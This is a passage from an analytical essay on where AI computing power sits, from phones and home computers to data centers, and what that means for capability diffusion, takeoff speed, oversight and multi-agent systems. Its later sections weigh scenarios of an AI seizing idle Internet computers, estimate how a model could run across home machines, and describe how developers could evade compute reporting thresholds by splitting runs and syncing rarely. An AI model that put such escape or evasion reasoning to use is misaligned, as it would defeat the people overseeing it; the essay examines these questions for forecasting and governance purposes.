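In another small test, the researchers gave models 245 multi-step tasks that required tools such as a command line. On 80 of these, MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5 percent of the time on the M4 Max and 39.7 percent on a server with eight H100s, a difference well within the margin of error. The desktop took 22.3 seconds per task and the server took 2 seconds.

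The M4 Max was 3.7 times as accurate per watt as eight H100s because it draws much less power, but it took so much longer that it used almost three times as much energy per task. Energy per task determines the electricity bill, while accuracy per watt is useful to someone worried about heat or the capacity of a power socket. Slow memory is also more annoying on long tasks, since an assistant may have to generate thousands of tokens before it can report a result.

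### Models and assistants on devices

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the Pixel 8 Pro phone, in versions with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. Apple introduced a model of about 3 billion parameters for iPhones in 2024. Both models are close to the size in the example above, which suits a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory. Apple designed its system to send harder requests to larger models on its own servers, so a user may not know whether an answer came from the phone or from a data center.

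By 2026, programmers were also building open-source assistants to run on people's own machines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list several, including OpenClaw, which was first released in November 2025 and runs on personal computers. Another, PicoClaw, needs less than 10 megabytes of memory and runs on a $10 computer, and MimiClaw runs on a $5 microcontroller, the kind of chip used in appliances.

The $5 chip almost certainly doesn't run the assistant's language model, so the assistant is less like Vinge's network of embedded processors than it sounds. Ten megabytes can hold only 20 million parameters at 4 bits each, about a ninetieth of the smaller version of Gemini Nano. The program on the chip can control when to send a request to a model and how to use the response, while the model runs on a larger computer.

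Small models improved partly because their developers trained them on the output of large ones, a method called distillation. Ordinary text shows only which word the writer chose, but a large model can give a probability for every possible next token, such as 0.7 for "car", 0.2 for "truck" and almost nothing for "banana". The small model then also learns which alternatives were reasonable. A simpler version trains the small model on answers written by the large one. Google trained Gemini Nano by distillation from larger Gemini models.

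Epoch AI lists an example of the simpler form of distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's output. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model of the same family and size that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 scored 62 percent. Part of the gain probably came from reasoning at greater length before answering. The small model still got its new ability from a large one that DeepSeek had already trained in a data center, so distillation lets devices run better models but doesn't remove the need for central training.

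### How far home models lag behind the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It estimated that open models of any size lagged the best by 5 to 22 months. The comparison below uses scores that Epoch AI collected up to August 2025 and matches a leading home model with the earlier frontier model whose score was closest.

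| Test | Home model | Earlier frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 74 | o1: 75 | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3 30B-A3B: 53 | o1: 52 | 8 months |
| LMArena rating | Qwen3 30B-A3B: 1,382 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1,385 | 5 months |

The five-month gap probably understates the lag, because o1 had a higher LMArena rating (1,398) and came out almost eight months before the home model. Epoch AI also says the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. The measured lag also depends on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025 and small enough for a phone, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lag of about 10 months. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test, it scored 52 percent, close to Claude 2.1 from November 2023,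 a lag of about 21 months.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. If frontier models start improving faster, that difference will grow even if a home model stays eight months behind.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that open models on personal computers are accessible to billions of people, so a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage without improving its models. The conclusion is persuasive, but "billions" is an exaggeration for the models in this comparison, because far fewer people own a top gaming card. People without one could still use the same models cheaply through an online provider.

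### Sharing one model among home computers

People whose computers are too small to run a model can divide it among several machines. Petals, a project of the BigScience research workshop, has each participant's graphics card run some of the model's layers, as SWARM does in training. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* claims up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and up to 4 for Falcon (180 billion).

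This is feasible because the computers exchange little data. Between layers, Llama 2 70B represents each token as 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A home connection of 60 megabits per second sends that in about 2 milliseconds, but would take hours to send the gradient for the same model.

Delay is a bigger problem. At 6 tokens per second, each token takes 167 milliseconds, which is enough time for only three messages between computers if each message takes 50 milliseconds. Each token depends on the one before it, so the computers ordinarily can't start on the next token early. More participants can serve more users, but they don't speed up any one user's answer, and splitting the model among more machines slows that answer down.

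At six tokens per second, Petals is usable for a short chat and much faster than running the model from a disk. A disk that reads an assumed 5 gigabytes per second would take 14 seconds per token for a 70-gigabyte model. But if a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, a Petals user would wait 28 minutes.

Petals is one of the closest working examples of what Digital Gaia required, since it pools ordinary people's machines to run models too large for any one of them to hold. But those models still get their abilities from central training by companies such as Meta, and participants run them on graphics cards rather than embedded processors.

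### The memory shortage of 2026

Devices need more memory to run better models, but in 2026 data centers bought so much of it that phones and laptops became more expensive. Memory makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI accelerators use, because it earned them more. Memory prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, as cited in *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026).

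Analysts expected people to buy fewer devices, but their estimates of the decline differed. In February, the research firm IDC expected phone sales to fall 12.9 percent in 2026, to 1.12 billion, and the average price to rise 14 percent, to $523. Gartner expected phone shipments to fall 8.4 percent and PC shipments 10.4 percent, according to The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs*. By November, Wang (2026) was reporting a larger fall in shipments of phones' main chips in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, and expected memory prices to keep rising through 2027. Phone makers can use up chips they already have, so chip shipments may fall faster than phone sales.

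Cheap phones were affected most. In early 2026, memory made up 59 percent of component costs in phones under $400, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Rao (2026), *Thanks, AI companies*. Omdia still expected shipments of phones above $400 to grow by 5.7 percent. Those phones are the most likely to run a language model well, so the fall in total sales probably overstates the damage to AI on phones.

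A cut in each device's memory would do more harm. Knight, in *AI-driven chip shortage could mean your next smartphone or laptop will have less RAM*, repeats a leaker's claim that phones with 12 gigabytes would become rarer and phones with 4 gigabytes more common. That is weak evidence, but the research firm TrendForce also expected mid-range laptops to settle at 8 gigabytes and high-end ones at 16 instead of 32 or 64. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter fills 19 percent of an 8-gigabyte phone's memory and 38 percent of a 4-gigabyte phone's. Gartner expected consumers to keep their PCs 20 percent longer, which would delay the spread of machines built for AI.

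Expensive memory gives data centers an advantage because many users can share one copy of a model. Putting a 1.5-gigabyte model on a billion phones takes 1.5 billion gigabytes of memory, almost as much as 20 million H100 accelerators have at 80 gigabytes each. Each phone's share goes unused by the model while the owner is asleep or using other apps. Phone memory is slower and cheaper than an accelerator's, so the two totals would not cost the same.

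### Why old capabilities spread while new ones appear in data centers

Local models quickly caught up with older frontier models, yet the frontier stayed in data centers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how the same progress can cause both. It adapts the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data a model needs.

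Suppose a developer spends i dollars on computation for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with b operations performs, f_a(b). The model's performance is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less every year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model every year, including for the developer with the largest budget (the performance effect).

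Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Pilz and colleagues report that computing per dollar doubled about every two years and that better algorithms halved the required computation every nine months. Over four years, hardware would improve 4-fold and algorithms 40-fold, for a combined improvement of about 160-fold, which is fairly close to the fall in cost.

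As a hypothetical example, suppose training costs fall tenfold every two years and a model with some new capability costs $1 billion to train today. A company that spends $100 million on each model can afford it in two years, a business with $1 million in six, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in ten. By then, the company can train a model that would cost $10 trillion at today's prices, so the hobbyist has gained a great deal but hasn't caught up.

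The largest developers have increased their budgets. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Large developers also keep many of their better algorithms secret, and some design their own chips. These advantages lengthen their lead over developers whose budgets stay the same.

The argument is weaker for tasks where performance can't improve much further. Programs could recognize more than 99 percent of handwritten digits by the early 2000s, so further spending gained almost nothing and those who spent less caught up. Everyday chat may be approaching a similar point. By 2025, local models succeeded on about 98 percent of the chat prompts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted by difficulty. But on the hardest sixth of the reasoning problems, local models improved only from 3.3 percent in 2023 to 4.7 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is low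 partly because the researchers put problems in this group when current models couldn't solve them.

A fixed set of questions also measures the access effect much better than the performance effect. The chat prompts came from a month of ChatGPT traffic, and people asked for what models could do at the time. If users later assign frontier models a week's programming or a long research project, phones may handle nearly all the old requests while data centers still do most of the work.

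Capabilities spread faster when a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2. A home user may then be months behind instead of years, but still depends on a large developer's decision to publish.

A developer can stop serving a model from its data center, but once it publishes the model, it can't reliably delete the copies on other people's devices. Pilz and colleagues call publication irreversible because the developer can no longer impose rules or withdraw access once others hold copies. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that misuse is also harder to monitor when a model runs on someone's own machine.

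Dangerous capabilities should also appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread later. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that these developers test for such capabilities early and use the delay to prepare defenses, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack can be much easier than defense. The delay may also be short. If home models are 6 to 12 months behind, everyone else would have roughly that long to prepare after a developer publishes a model with a dangerous capability.

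## What concentrated hardware implies for takeoff scenarios

How fast a takeoff could go depends partly on how much suitable hardware is already running when the necessary software appears. In the 1990s no company had data centers full of AI chips, so some forecasters expected that hardware to come from computers on the Internet.

### Idle computers as a hardware overhang

In a September 1998 email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues, Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" as the most likely future. His second most likely future was no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage such complex software. He said it was foolish to bet on any of this. By 2005, he was using the distributed scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff.

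The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also took part, treated the network as a supply of raw computing power. He thought that he and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build a superhuman AI in five years on hardware equal to one human brain. With less hardware, he thought it might take ten years but would still be possible with "a substantial fraction of the current Internet". That would not have been enough for the methods that later worked. If each of the 200 million computers Kevin Kelly counted in the late 1990s performed 10^8 FLOP/s (an assumed figure), together they would have needed 16 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, even with perfect links between them. A far more efficient method, which nobody had, might have needed much less computation.

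Forecasters later called this kind of reserve a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Many copies of the first such system could then be running soon after it is developed.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the common argument that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. As summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a hardware overhang arises only if software is what holds AI back. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, so growth at first can't be much faster than hardware growth. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving for years after it could have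 run a human-level AI. Whoever then finds the right software can run many copies at once, or one very fast one. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff should be fairly gradual and a late one sharp.

A year later, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, added the Internet to this argument. As quoted in *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), he expected the first AI to start on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and then to find "an Internet worth of computers to take over". His argument assumes that the world's idle computers greatly outperform the AI's first machine, that the AI can seize them, and that they can run it.

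The first assumption is only partly true today. On nominal figures, the phones, home computers and other edge devices counted earlier have about 18 times the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center. That is a large advantage, but only about one order of magnitude, and it requires combining every such device in the world.

Whether an AI could seize them is a question of computer security, which the concentration of hardware doesn't settle. But an AI that succeeded would gain less than the number of machines suggests. Ten million home computers with graphics cards, a tenth of the assumed world total, have a nominal computing power of about 500,000 H100s, a third of Colossus 2's.

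The third assumption is the weakest. Suppose the AI has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A gaming computer with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory might hold 12.5 gigabytes of them, so one copy needs 40 computers. Each computer can download its part in about half an hour over a 60-megabit connection, but generating text is slow because every token has to pass through all 40 computers. At 50 milliseconds per message, each token takes two seconds, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes over five and a half hours.

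Ten million computers could hold 250,000 such copies, and together they might be dangerous if the work could be divided into many separate tasks. But the copies would run much more slowly than the same model in a data center, and they could hardly train a better model over home connections. An AI that wanted more hardware would gain more from renting or stealing time on data-center chips.

Even in large data centers, the extra computing power available is limited. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had obtained all the rest, it would have had 7 to 10 times as much. Other companies were using the remaining chips for cloud services, advertising and their own models, and would have noticed the loss.

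### The overhang left by training

AI has developed more like the scenario Sandberg predicted if hardware was the limit. The best models needed about as much computing power as their developers could buy, and each generation needed more. But Sandberg also expected the first human-level AI in that scenario to leave little hardware for extra copies. This doesn't follow for a trained model, because training takes far more computation than running one copy, so the hardware used for training can run many copies.

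The size of this gap follows from the earlier estimates of about 6N FLOP per token for training and 2N for running a model with N parameters. If training on D tokens takes a period T, the same chips, working at the same rate, can afterwards produce

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

tokens per second. The number of parameters cancels out. A model trained on 14 trillion tokens in 90 days leaves its developer with enough hardware for 5.4 million tokens per second, or about 108,000 copies that each write 50 tokens per second. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, so the real number would be lower, but even a tenth of it would be more than 10,000 copies.

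There is a hardware overhang in the 2020s, but it is in data centers and belongs to whoever trained the model. It recurs with every new model, as long as developers keep training on large numbers of chips. Sandberg's case for a gradual takeoff is therefore weaker than it looked in 2010. Thousands of copies of a model would speed up progress only if they could do useful research without more hardware.

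### Growth in one project or across an economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a later live debate.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that builds tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated an industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community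 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought an AI would be different because it could improve the thing that does the improving. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers, but left their brains as they were. In Yudkowsky (2008), *Hard Takeoff*, he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a constant effort produces a constant gain, ability y grows in a straight line, y = mt. If ability itself drives further gains, then

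dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt)

for a starting ability of 1. Yudkowsky didn't insist on this particular curve. He argued that such a loop would either run out of improvements quickly or race ahead, and that it was very unlikely to have exactly the diminishing returns needed for growth at a pace humans could follow.

A reader objected in the comments that m can take any value, so the equation draws no line between fast and slow. The objection is sound, and the slightly more general equation dy/dt = my^r strengthens it. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. With r = 0.9, each doubling takes only 7 percent longer than the one before, and after ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, the doubling time is twice what it was at the start. Moderate growth, which neither dies out quickly nor explodes, therefore doesn't require one exact value of r.

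Another commenter expected an AI's mind to consist mostly of a vast number of learned values and connections, with relatively little code to optimize, and that prediction has held up well. Because an AI like that can't improve itself much by rewriting a few files, it has to design a better training method and run it, which takes chips and time.

Hanson listed factors that determine how far one competitor gets ahead of the others. Large differences in resources help the leader, as does a prize that the first to arrive can take and defend. Information leaks and competitors' dependence on one another's products help the followers. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the case of an AI that takes over the Internet's poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs.

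Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the items in this list points in both directions. Resources were unequal between the leading developers and everyone else, but not among the leaders. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, a lead of just over three months at fourfold annual growth. Leading developers depend on one another, since Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceXAI, which both train competing models. Capabilities also leak to smaller competitors within months through open models and distillation. But large developers keep many of their best methods secret, which removes one of the leaks that Hanson's argument relied on.

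The concentration of hardware makes growth driven by thousands of roughly equal contributors across the whole economy less likely, at least at the frontier. But several companies with similar hardware are still competitors, and Hanson's argument could apply to them, so the concentration doesn't settle the debate.

The speed of progress relative to the leader's head start matters more, so a small lead is reassuring only if the takeoff is slow. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI begins to speed up its research. If research goes twice as fast, the company makes six months' worth of ordinary progress before the next company reaches the same point. If it goes 30 times as fast, the company makes seven and a half years' worth. The follower would still be only three months behind, but the difference in ability during those months could be enormous.

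### How data centers could speed a takeoff

A data center can put an improvement into use almost at once. A 500-gigabyte model takes 5 seconds to copy over a link of 100 gigabytes per second. If every server with a copy sends it to another server in each round, the number of copies doubles each time and exceeds 10,000 after 14 rounds, or 70 seconds. Loading and testing the model would take longer, but not weeks. A new model for phones has to be small enough to fit on them, and it spreads only as owners connect their phones and install it.

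The owner of a large fleet of chips can also switch them from one use to another. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 40 percent for research (invented figures). If it turned away every customer, it would have 2.5 times as much computing power for research, an increase that would take about eight months at OpenAI's 2025 growth rate in computing power. It would also lose the income that pays for the chips, so it would probably do this only if it expected a very large gain.

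Thermostats and brake controllers number in the billions, but their owners bought them for particular jobs and still need those jobs done. A takeoff in the Digital Gaia scenario would therefore have to use whatever capacity those jobs left over.

Fast links between chips would help AI researchers as well as AI models. An experiment that trains a medium-sized model needs a group of closely connected chips, and a company with a large data center can run many such experiments at once. Its AI systems could write an experiment, start it and read the result in the same building. If the experiments had to run on volunteers' computers, even very clever researchers would wait much longer for each result.

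### Chips, power and experiments as limits

The same reliance on data centers could slow a takeoff, depending on which part of the work AI speeds up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods; in the chip technology loop, it designs better chips; and in the chip production loop, it helps build more of them. Better software can run on the chips a company already has, but better chips have to be manufactured first, and a large increase in the number of chips eventually requires new factories and power plants.

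An example Yudkowsky published in the 1990s shows why these delays matter. He imagined human-level computers that take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers then do the same research in one year, the next ones in six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, never exceeds four years, so computing power would become infinite in the fourth year. If manufacturing adds six months to every doubling, however fast the design work goes, the doublings take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year and so on, and never less than six months. Computers would then be four times as fast after four years, and their speed would keep growing rapidly without ever becoming infinite.

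Yudkowsky told Finney and colleagues that he meant the example to illustrate feedback, not to describe a realistic scenario. Hanson also objected that many more people were working on computer hardware than fifty years earlier, yet the doubling time hadn't fallen in proportion. Adding researchers, human or artificial, may do less than the example assumes.

Actual hardware growth is much slower than the growth either version eventually reaches. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chip production roughly doubles every year. If the world's chips could run 270 million AI workers in one year, they could run about 540 million the next. According to the article, few people still expect an overnight takeoff, because experiments and training runs take time, but a takeoff over several months is possible.

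Leading developers have so far increased their computing power faster than the total supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it, but this can't continue for long. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing power will reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep up fourfold growth, companies would have to more than double their spending on AI chips and data centers every year. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

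These delays don't directly apply to the software loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all the research, progress could plausibly keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. The main objection is that AI research needs ideas and also experiments, which require chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the objection with a formula from economics. Let L be the amount of research labor and K the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today. With equal weights on the two, the speed of progress is

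(0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, more labor alone cannot raise the speed beyond a fixed limit. With ρ = −0.2, Forethought gives that limit as about 30 times today's speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The equal weights used here give 32 times. The second column of speeds covers the case where computing power is harder to replace.

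| Research labor, with computing power unchanged | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 million times | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 4.0 |

The limit depends so heavily on ρ that we can't use the formula to predict whether a software takeoff would be fast. A limit of 4 would compress ten years of progress into two and a half, while a limit of 30 would compress it into four months. With ρ = −0.1, the limit would be about 1,000. Nobody has seen AI research with a million times today's labor, so any estimate of ρ has to come from much smaller changes. The formula also holds K fixed, which leaves out the fact that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

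Under the formula, when research labor is practically unlimited, the speed of progress is proportional to computing power, K. A developer with twice the computing power then moves twice as fast, and clever researchers elsewhere can't make up the difference. A hard limit on computing power would slow the takeoff but strengthen the owners of the largest data centers. If labor could easily replace computing power, the takeoff would be faster, but a smaller company with a good enough model might keep up.

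### What outsiders could see

A frontier training run needs equipment that is hard to hide. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own data centers capable of training frontier models, even if they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Using many small sites instead of one large one would do little to hide the run, because the owner would still have to connect them with a lot of fiber-optic cable. Cloud companies also record how heavily customers use their chips and how much data they send, so they know who is renting a lot of computing power.

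*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) likewise describes large data centers as an attractive target for AI governance, citing Sastry and colleagues (2024). The sites are easy to detect, and a few companies own them. A government that wants to oversee the most capable models can require developers to report any training run above a set threshold, such as a number of FLOP.

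Outsiders can see concentrated hardware, but not what it is doing. A satellite can show that a site has more cooling equipment than last year, but not whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running experiments designed by an AI. In a software takeoff, the models could improve rapidly while the building, the chips and the power bill stayed the same. Employees would probably notice first, and a company that feared its competitors would have a reason to keep them quiet. Forethought recommends monitoring for early signs of a software takeoff, but monitors would need access to the company's research, not just a list of its chips.

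Developers can also evade thresholds by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a developer performs 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of four companies. No company sees a run above the threshold, although the total is 1.6 × 10^25. The companies could discover this by sharing records. They might also look for regular bursts of traffic between sites, but training methods that rarely synchronize make the pattern harder to recognize. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer that wanted to hide could wait longer between exchanges.

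Reinforcement learning may make detection even harder, because it needs less communication between machines. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well enough to be sure.

### Who could stop it

When training happens in a few data centers, a small number of people can stop it. The developer can end the run, and if it rents its chips, so can the company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a government could intervene through either the developer or the chip owner. In Vinge's world of networked objects, a shutdown would require millions of owners to disconnect their own devices.

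A developer that can stop may not be willing to, because if it stops alone it could lose its lead to a competitor with similar hardware. Each developer therefore has a reason to continue until the others agree to stop as well. Five companies can reach such an agreement more easily than five thousand, but it still has to cover all of the leaders, including any in countries that don't cooperate. A faster takeoff also leaves them less time to negotiate. If progress were 30 times as fast as usual, AI would advance as much during a month of talks as it ordinarily would in two and a half years.

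Concentrated hardware limits the problem posed by copies of the largest models that have already left the data center. Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters doesn't let everyone run it at scale, since that takes specialized chips that most people can't afford. Someone who stole a frontier model would face the same difficulty. Shutting down the main data centers would therefore remove most of the capacity to run such a model, but people could still run the small models already on their own computers.

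The more serious objection concerns networks with no central operator. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which the participants' machines coordinate directly, check one another's work and keep running when some drop out. Nobody could shut down such a network through a single company. When they wrote in 2025, no training project had fully achieved this. Even Covenant-72B sent all its updates through one company's storage service, where a government could have stopped it.

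A network that nobody can shut down would also have trouble leading a takeoff. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that helps scattered machines train together and apply it to far more chips. Startups working on these methods had raised about $145 million in venture capital, and one aimed to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B, released later, roughly matched a model from 2023. For now, such a network is more likely to reproduce capabilities that AI already has than to develop new ones.

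Spreading hardware out also has benefits, because a company that can stop a takeoff can also direct it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would spread the location and ownership of hardware across perhaps a dozen countries, rather than across billions of devices. Each site could still be large enough to monitor and switch off, but stopping all of them would require more governments to agree.

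## Distributed intelligence as many AI agents in data centers, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several researchers have described a distributed route to general AI in which the cooperating units are trained models instead of small processors. The units are usually AI agents, programs in which a model chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, and then uses the result to choose the next one. A thousand agents may all be copies of one model, each with its own task and record of what it has done. They can divide up work even if they all run in the same data center.

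### Three versions of the idea

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general AI need not be a single agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translation or engineering design. The collection is general because one of its services develops new services. If no system can do some task, the development service builds one that can. Drexler also wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence" in slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019).

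Drexler also expected the services to automate AI research. AI systems would improve through the research process as a whole, and no single system would have to rewrite itself.

A single system that learned very different tasks well would count against Drexler's model. He found it hard to imagine what such learning could mean across the full range of human knowledge. By 2026, one language model could translate, write programs and answer chemistry questions, so he seems to have overestimated the need for separate systems. But he also pointed to a 2017 translation model that had learned to divide its work among thousands of small internal "experts", and mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral still work this way. The division of labor he expected exists, though much of it is inside models that one company trains as a whole.

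Drexler expected central training to dominate because of the advantages of pooling experience. If N self-driving cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, an event that one car would meet once in a century happens almost three times a day. He considered ownership a separate question, because either one company or many could run the services.

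Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general alone. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report.

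Their main argument is economic. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialized agents, and other programs send each task to a suitable one. Standard communication protocols make agents easier to connect, so the network grows denser. General ability could then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks, and people might not recognize it at first.

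The argument explains why customers would use many agents, but it doesn't show that the agents can do more together. Sending easy work to a cheap agent saves money but doesn't make the network more capable than its best model. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the network must routinely solve problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Their hypothesis would fail if a single model became general first, or if groups outperformed their members in only a few fields. In late 2025 they noted that most models still couldn't handle programming tasks that take a person three hours. Single agents have improved since, which leaves fewer problems that only a group can solve.

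*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) makes the broadest case for distributed intelligence. It argues that intelligence has always been social and that its next great increase will come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. It contrasts this with the older idea of a single giant mind, for which it cites Vinge's 1993 essay. But one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a large computer network together with its users, which is close to the paper's own view.

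Evans and his coauthors draw their best evidence from single models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, their text often reads like a debate in which different voices question and correct one another. The researchers report that strengthening this style made the models more accurate. This result doesn't establish that separate agents would do better than one, because a single model wrote the whole debate.

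Two early examples of agents in the outside world are the OpenClaw assistant and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook "a uniquely messy corpus" and cautions that some of the supposed agents behind a paper on a similar site might be humans. Posts on such sites are therefore weak evidence of what agents can do together.

This third version is hard to test. Evans and colleagues say the intelligence explosion is in a sense already here, and they count people who work with AI as part of it, so almost any future in which people use AI would fit their account. A testable version would be the claim that spending money on organizing agents better raises their ability more than spending the same amount on a single agent.

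### Many agents compared with one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most careful comparison so far. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every system the same tools and instructions and compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them.
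- In a centralized group, a lead agent assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralized group, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid group has a lead agent, but the others can also exchange messages directly.

One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst kinds of group.

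| Tasks | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The centralized group raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks did not divide this way. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and had to use part of its budget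 for messages.

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of group, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3 percent. The effect varied so widely that this average is less useful than knowing which tasks divide well. Independent groups did worst overall, succeeding 37.0 percent of the time, against 46.6 percent for single agents. These groups did not vote on their answers, and an agent that acts in several steps can carry an early mistake into all the later ones.

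Token use may not have been as equal across systems as the study intended. Kim and colleagues report that they gave all systems the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They also report that centralized groups had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, although the two succeeded about equally often. The two statements can't both refer to the same token count. If the groups used about three times as many tokens, the case for groups is even weaker than the average result suggests.

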